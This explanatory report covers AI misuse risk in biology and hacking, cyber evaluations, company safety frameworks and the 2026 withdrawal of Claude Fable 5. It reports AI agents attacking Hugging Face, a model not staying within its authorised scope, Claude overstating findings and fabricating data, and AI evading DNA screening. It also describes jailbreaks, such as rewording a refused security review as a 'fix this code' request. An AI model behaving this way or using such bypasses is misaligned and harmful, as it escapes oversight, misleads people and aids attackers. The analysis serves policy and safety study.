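Esvelt demonstrated the problem for the White House in 2023. He asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass casualties, put the separate components in test tubes and had a colleague take them to a meeting on biological risks. The demonstration showed that access to the materials was poorly controlled, but nobody assembled them, so it did not show that a novice could have made the pathogen.

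AI may also make screening harder. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites tests in which AI agents were better at evading screening than the median human expert. Screening systems that rely on fixed lists may therefore need to improve as models do.

### How likely is an epidemic?

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI reached certain abilities. Parry and colleagues later put a similar question to their 77 forecasters, but also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion. Their definition covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks.

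*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead uses a simple model to estimate the risk from lone attackers. The model assumes that AI enables another 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack.

| Source | Assumption | Annual risk without it | Annual risk with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches the best team of virologists on the VCT | 0.3% | 1.5% |
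| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% | 1.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The same, with model safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Parry and colleagues | A repeat trial finds 25% success with models and 5% without | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | AI helps lone attackers as described above | 0.15% | 1.0% |

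An annual risk of 1.5% adds up to about 14% over ten years (1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.14), compared with 3% for an annual risk of 0.3%. In the model of lone attackers, the extra risk amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the added probability of 0.85 percentage points gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, so a few very large disasters account for most of the expected harm. In another version of the report, the risk rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, which gives some idea of how much such results depend on their inputs.

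The jump to 1.5% needs particular caution. AI had already met the VCT condition when the institute published its study in July 2025, yet the forecasters Parry and colleagues later surveyed still put the risk at 0.3%. They were different people answering a slightly different question, but the gap suggests that experts had taken a high VCT score to indicate much more practical ability than it did.

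Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the annual risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Estimates had varied widely before the results came out, with a quarter of the people surveyed putting the annual risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

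The safeguards in the third row are closed weights and measures against jailbreaks, which the experts considered together with compulsory DNA screening. If the weights of a model that capable leaked, society would have to rely much more on screening.

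## Would an unguarded model make large-scale cyberattacks possible?

The novices in the laboratory trial could ask a model for advice but had to do the physical work themselves. Hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model can carry out an attack as well as plan it. An unguarded model could therefore do more of the work for a hacker than for someone trying to make a virus.

### How hacking differs from biology

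An attacker whose intrusion fails loses some computing time, usually learns the result quickly, and can move on to another target, whereas a failed experiment can set a biologist back weeks. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into any one company. If the chances are independent, an attacker who tries 300 companies has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). In reality the chances aren't independent, because companies use much of the same software, so a single flaw can expose thousands of them and fixing it can protect them all.

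The other big difference is that software flaws can be repaired more easily than a population can be protected against a new biological virus. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's developer, who can send every user a patch (a corrected version). But the developer has to write the patch and get users to install it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has left open.

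### When a costly attack becomes a catastrophe

Most cyberattacks cost their victims money, sometimes a great deal. NotPetya, malware that spread through companies around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, but it did not cause mass deaths.

To cause deaths on that scale, an attack would probably have to cut off something people need to stay alive, such as electricity, clean water or hospital care. It would have to do this in many places at once, and for longer than people can cope. An attacker who breaks into a power company's office network still has to reach the systems that control the machinery, know how to misuse them, and stop engineers from switching to manual control or restoring the systems from backups. A model that is excellent at breaking into networks may therefore make theft and extortion much more common without making a catastrophe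 likely.

### What models did on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

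AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be luck. A second simulation, Cooling Tower, gives clearer evidence of progress. It is also closer to the catastrophic case because it includes industrial control systems. The April version got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never completed the simulation, while the newer version completed it in three of ten attempts.

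AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Those rates amount to almost a threefold and almost a sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. But only six tasks in the test take an expert eight hours or more, and these two models solve nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure how good they are.

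The simulated networks are easier to attack than many real ones. The model starts with access to the network, which a real intruder must first obtain. There are no security staff or defensive tools to stop it, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. An attacker with a large budget might get better results than AISI did, since the model's performance was still improving when each attempt reached AISI's computing limit.

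The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is better evidence about real networks, because OpenAI's agents got into a working company's servers. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests suggest that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, removing the safeguards made a practical difference.

### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

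In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). On 1 September it gave that model, GPT-6 Astra, its Critical rating, which no earlier model had received. A model gets the rating if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
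- It can devise a new kind of attack on well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI's published evidence is mainly about the first condition. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI made a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it wrote a file that took control of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to give an ordinary user account full control of a well-protected operating system.

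These targets were much harder than AISI's networks, so the results remove some of the doubt about simulations. They still don't include an attack on a live network defended by a security team. Both conditions also describe skill rather than harm, so a model can meet them without anyone having shown that it could shut down a power grid.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to avoid a rating that requires more safeguards, and it delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen them. But companies may also benefit from a reputation for powerful models. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview as too dangerous to release, some sceptics called the claim marketing, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026).

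Two days after the rating, OpenAI released Astra broadly, but at first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring add further protection.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Hackers have already used guarded models in real attacks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes suspicious activity that the company noticed in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributed the activity with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology and finance companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming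 tool, to automate 80–90% of the work, from exploring networks to preparing stolen data for removal, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). The attackers' own software broke the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to Claude.

Many security specialists were unimpressed. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained to CyberScoop that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that the report gave no indicators of compromise, the traces (such as network addresses) that other organisations can search for in their own systems. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that, without them, defenders couldn't tell whether they had been victims too. A consultant quoted by The Stack called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". According to Briefly's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous*, Anthropic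 admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data.

The critics are right that outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. Even if it is accurate, it measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much uplift it gave, since a skilled state group could perhaps have broken into the same organisations without it. But saving labour matters for the scale of attacks, because a group limited only by staff time could run five to ten times as many operations if it automated 80–90% of the work.

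Had the group used stolen weights instead of Anthropic's service, only the targets would have had a chance to notice.

A year later, there was still no sign that attacks had surged along with newly found flaws. Of about 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only around 200 were on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to use, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The list can't include flaws that attackers have used without anyone noticing, and one flaw in widely used software can do more damage than thousands of obscure ones. Still, finding more flaws doesn't automatically lead to more successful attacks.

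### Project Glasswing and the head-start argument

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. On 7 April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the project's cost at more than $100 million.

In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that other companies would soon have equally capable models and that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It argued that defenders should therefore get to use such a model before attackers do.

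This only works if defenders repair the flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. There is some evidence that they would. Hackaday reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote login, have seen several cases in which AI tools found a flaw and another researcher later found it independently. So a repair can remove a flaw that an attacker would have used, and a known flaw left open is unlikely to stay secret.

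In the first weeks, Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet services for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

### How many flaws did developers repair?

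Alongside the partners' work, Anthropic scanned open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. The November figures come from a public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
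| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November column also includes flaws found by other Claude models. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any crash or suspected flaw that Claude reports, before anyone has checked it, so comparing patches with candidates gives a rate of under 2% and makes the project look worse than it was. The table also leaves out what companies repaired in their own products. Microsoft, one of the partners, shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Hackaday credits AI tools for the increase, though not Mythos Preview in particular.

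Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck was more critical. He found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). His count is lower than the dashboard's because it includes only flaws the ledger marks as fixed, but both counts show that repairs lagged far behind discoveries.

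People are the main bottleneck in fixing flaws, because someone has to confirm that each flaw is real, report it and write a patch. This takes two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that used the publicly available Opus 4.7 on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. That is a reason to give many defenders a good model rather than only giving a few the best one.

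The quality of the reports also varies. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability, while six were confirmed as low in severity. Anton Arapov of the encryption project OpenSSL said the reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better (Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026)).

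A patch protects nobody until users install it. The security company Tuskira estimates that it takes three to five months from the first private report of a flaw for a business to install the fix, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). In the meantime, the patch can help attackers. In TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, Jim Reavis, head of the Cloud Security Alliance, calls it a "complete blueprint" for an exploit.

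Two flaws in PHP, a programming language built into many network devices, show how long that gap can last. In November 2026 attackers were using them to break into firewalls from Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. Seven other manufacturers had fixes for only some or none of their affected products, according to TecnoAndroid's *Eclypsium, le falle più sfruttate arrivano da software di terzi*. Check Point also reported attacks that installed malware able to erase data. Nothing in the article links AI to these attacks, but a model that writes exploits quickly would make such delays more dangerous.

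### Who missed the head start, and how long did it last?

The launch partners named in Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) include Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, but no power or water company. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, focusing on power, water, healthcare and communications, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Most of the organisations whose failure could kill people therefore started two months after the launch partners. Most small hospitals and utilities still had no access and had to wait for their suppliers' patches. Unauthorised users had gained access to the model through a contractor in April.

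Mythos Preview's lead over other models was brief, and some doubt that it was ever large. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, on sale since February, had already found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models is "just not true" (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Mozilla's results suggest that Mythos was much better than Opus 4.6, unless Mozilla had also become better at using such tools. Schneier's view is better supported in the case of GPT-5.5, which by May had finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as many as Mythos Preview had in April.

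Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a guarded model of the same class, to the public in June, about nine weeks after Glasswing began. In July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a weaker model that attackers could run unobserved.

Nine weeks is less than the three to five months that Tuskira estimates a fix takes to reach a business. At that pace, the fix for a flaw reported in Glasswing's first week would have reached businesses between July and September, after Fable 5's release and, in many cases, after Kimi K3's.

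## How do company safety policies and laws turn these risks into reasons to wait?

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview after seeing what the model could do. Developers use safety frameworks to try to settle such decisions in advance. A developer lists the abilities it would consider dangerous and the protection each would require, then tests its models for those abilities. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

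### What the if-then rule commits a company to

If a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have certain security measures and safeguards in place before proceeding. People can accept this rule without agreeing on when dangerous models will arrive. A sceptic who thinks they are decades away gives up little by accepting it, because a company has to wait only if a model reaches the threshold before the protections are ready.

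A company's safety framework may require it to delay training, internal use or release, because thieves can steal weights before a release, while outsiders can jailbreak a model only once they have access to it. METR found nine companies with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. Amazon, for example, had conditions only for halting a release.

The company also has to choose a baseline to compare the model with. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Fixing the baseline in the past avoids the problem that Wallace and colleagues warned about, in which each release looks harmless next to the one before. But a model can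 then cross a threshold without adding any risk, if anyone can already download something equally dangerous.

Some thresholds are very hard to test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon would have to be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Nobody can safely test this directly, so Anthropic has to rely on indirect evidence. It revised the definition in May 2026, saying that the new wording better matched the threat, and in June judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote the threshold, tested the model and judged the result itself, though both decisions may be right.

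### What the three leading frameworks hold back

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.0 (September 2025), calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's current protections, introduced with Claude Opus 4, are called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The table compares what each company has written about security and misuse.

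| Threshold | Security for the weights | Safeguards against misuse | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Classifiers at least as strong as the first version, access controls, bug bounties | No fixed step |
| Anthropic: replaces rare experts in making novel weapons | ASL-3 | The same, covering more kinds of use | No fixed step |
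| OpenAI: High | Security controls during development | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Release |
| OpenAI: Critical | Security controls during development | The same test, applied during development too | Further development and release |
| Google DeepMind: helps attackers with few or moderate resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Roughly RAND's SL2 | A documented safety argument that the company's reviewers accept | Release |

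Google DeepMind asks only for SL2 because it thinks attackers with few resources are unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That reasoning fails if a state gives those attackers a stolen copy.

In its table of thresholds, Anthropic plans weaker security for itself at the novel weapons threshold than it thinks the whole industry should have. It recommends that developers have security roughly at SL4, but its own plan is ASL-3, whose target looks slightly lower than SL3.

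OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another company releases a High model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and still protects its model better than the other company does. This rule prevents a pointless wait when another model already poses the danger, but it also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

No outsider can enforce the frameworks themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them. A board committee oversees those leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

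### Why OpenAI's Critical level reaches into development

OpenAI rates an ability High if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up a new route with no precedent. A model rated High needs security during development because its weights are worth stealing. But at that level OpenAI mainly wants to prevent harm from people using the model, so it can finish the safeguards against misuse just before release.

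A Critical model can do severe harm before any customer uses it. In its account of Astra, OpenAI warns of both malicious users and a model that takes harmful actions nobody authorised. A model can take such actions inside the company, during training or testing. An intruder or disloyal employee who reaches the model there may face fewer checks than the public would. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must therefore halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

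OpenAI applied the rule to Astra. On 6 August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. The next day it announced stricter security for its stronger models, including isolated test environments, limits on network access, and better protection and encryption of the weights. OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements, while those that did could continue.

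The pause is good evidence that a framework can slow a company down, because it was triggered by a test result rather than a theft or a public scandal. OpenAI also acted when a Critical rating was only a possibility, almost four weeks before confirming it. But the delay seems to have been short. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the pause, and some of that time would have gone on testing anyway. *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* (Fiegerman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the company needed "a little longer" but didn't want to keep powerful models for a chosen few.

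### Pauses that had another cause

OpenAI stopped other work that summer because its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It suspended certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed larger runs until 28 August. Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the attack and Astra's test results as separate developments but cites both as reasons for stronger protections.

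The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone stealing or jailbreaking a model, so the training pause that followed isn't an example of misuse risk delaying a developer. The same applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September after internal tests in which, according to Reuters, it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The remedies for misuse and for models exceeding their scope overlap, since an isolated test environment both contains a model and keeps intruders out. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each concern contributed to Astra's delay.

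The attack also led OpenAI to start rewriting its safety framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now says that frontier models should train without live internet access, and it accepts that the new requirements slow its releases.

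### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, went further than most later ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did.

Anthropic kept the promise for more than two years but loosened the rules around it. In October 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance and extended the usual interval between full assessments from three months to six. It also reported then that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability (Anthropic (2026) logs these changes). The incomplete testing is more serious than the trivial delay, because a threshold is useless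 if the test underestimates the model.

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established that the model could. The release went ahead because the protections were ready. Supporters can cite this as an example of how a framework should work, since the prospect of a delay gives a company a strong reason to finish its safeguards on time.

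But eight days before that release, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security was supposed to withstand. It had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained in its policy's changelog that the danger at this threshold comes from large numbers of people gaining unguarded access, which is more likely through a universal jailbreak than through theft. On this reasoning, a few employees who could steal the weights would make little difference. The argument is weaker if the thief publishes them. The timing also allowed critics to say that Anthropic had weakened the standard shortly before it had to meet it.

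### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise with separate lists of company plans and industry recommendations. Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on every developer. If one company pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

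Security was another reason, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company thought it might be unable to meet its own higher security levels alone, and cited RAND's view that strong protection against states would need help from national security agencies. If Anthropic had promised to wait for that protection, it could have had to stop indefinitely.

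The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defends it in a forum post, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But the employee concedes that people could easily have believed the company had committed to pausing even if competitors did not, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

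Critics object that a promise to pause that gives way to competition fails when it is most needed, because competition is what makes a company want to skip the pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, worry that other developers may now weaken their own commitments, though they also see value in a company being honest about its constraints. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Anthropic's wider strategy of building frontier models partly to set an example for other companies to copy. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the example isn't worth speeding up the race.

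Anthropic can fairly say the change is more honest, because a pledge it would have abandoned under pressure was worth less than it seemed. But the change still weakened a constraint. Before training a dangerous model without adequate protection, the company would previously have had to break or rewrite a public promise, and now it has to publish its reasons.

### What remains of the commitment

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, but only for what it calls "highly capable" models. These could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or their contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models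 can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

A model that could help build a biological weapon but couldn't automate AI research would trigger neither promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its judgement. But if the company wants to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose the same risk anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

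Public goals have replaced some of the old requirements. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined, and had "moderate confidence" that it would do so by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October with an automated system. This shows that goals can produce useful work without a threat to stop development, although Anthropic judged its own success and no release depended on the result.

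On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused anyway, suspending the general release of new advanced models and moving the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect weights from theft. Anthropic says no incident prompted the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants the industry to slow down (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

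So weight security has now contributed to a delay in training at Anthropic too, nine months after the company dropped its promise to delay training for that reason. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had been on the stock market for 11 days, and its shares rose on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts against the idea that investors will always punish a listed company for waiting.

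### What the law requires

In the European Union, the AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this group. Providers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that refuses, though the Act does not set a level of ability at which training must stop.

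A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply, and it contains the closest thing to an if-then rule in European regulation. METR notes that signatories define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level the model hasn't reached. They also agree to go ahead with development, release or use only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code's security commitment takes marginal risk into account by exempting any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public.

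California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of the voluntary system into a legal duty. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk and explain how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised copying. The law sets no minimum level of security and doesn't forbid any release, but a company that ignores its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had a market value of around $1.3 trillion in late November, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

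The California law holds companies to their own promises, which also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic handles some of its duties under the law in separate compliance documents, so the state can't necessarily enforce a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York came closer to legally requiring developers to wait. The RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed it that December after negotiating changes that made it much more like California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. At the federal level, Anthropic and several other leading developers signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026, but it commits them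 only to police themselves.

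## What happened when a jailbreak took a frontier model off the market?

In June 2026, after hearing about a jailbreak, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic's frontier model Claude Fable 5 off the market. Export controls normally govern goods and technology sent abroad, but the government did not use any law written for AI. Most of the public record about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal to lose. Officials gave their account in a letter, in remarks to reporters and later in testimony to Congress.

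### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. In the month before, it had doubled the staff working on the model's cyber safeguards. According to SC Media, participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, only two that each worked on a specific, fairly simple task. Other outside testers found a handful more, so Anthropic knew at launch that narrow jailbreaks existed.

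Soon after Fable 5's release, a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Liberator, claimed to have "liberated" it and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. It also argued that talking a model out of its refusals isn't a true jailbreak if the separate classifiers still work. This definition was convenient for Anthropic, whose own classification three weeks later counted minor bypasses as jailbreaks too.

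The security company 0DIN tried its catalogue of known jailbreaks on Fable 5. Eleven worked on the first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7 (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). 0DIN sells a tool for this kind of testing, and its count doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. Still, it suggests that Fable 5 was much harder to jailbreak than its predecessors, but far from impossible.

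### What Amazon's researchers found

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, gave Fable 5 some code with known flaws and asked for a security review, which the model refused. When they asked it to fix the code instead, it wrote patches, according to *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026). A model has to find a flaw before fixing it, so an attacker could use the same request to locate weaknesses. Anthropic says that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

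The description of the requests comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review Amazon's report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her and that the model was just "working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Defenders need to make requests like these. Amazon doesn't appear to have published the report, so few outsiders can check her reading of it.

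### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

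At least five other companies had also called officials by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative. Fortune (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

On Friday officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the less restricted version for trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national could use either model.

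US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

### What the government was afraid of

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official instead emphasised that the jailbreak had alarmed the administration and that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

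In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he named CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, as the body that makes such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the rules didn't require them to.

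A jailbreak of Fable 5 can't explain why the order included Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was open only to vetted partners. A dispute over access to Anthropic's Mythos models may explain more. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company's access when asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

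The government still had reason to worry. Within days of the release, a simple rewording had got past what Anthropic called its strongest safeguards, and officials could reasonably ask what a better-equipped attacker would find. Anthropic already barred users in adversary countries, but its September misuse report shows that people there can get access covertly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

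The government explained itself poorly, though. Anthropic says the letter gave no specifics about the national security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally.

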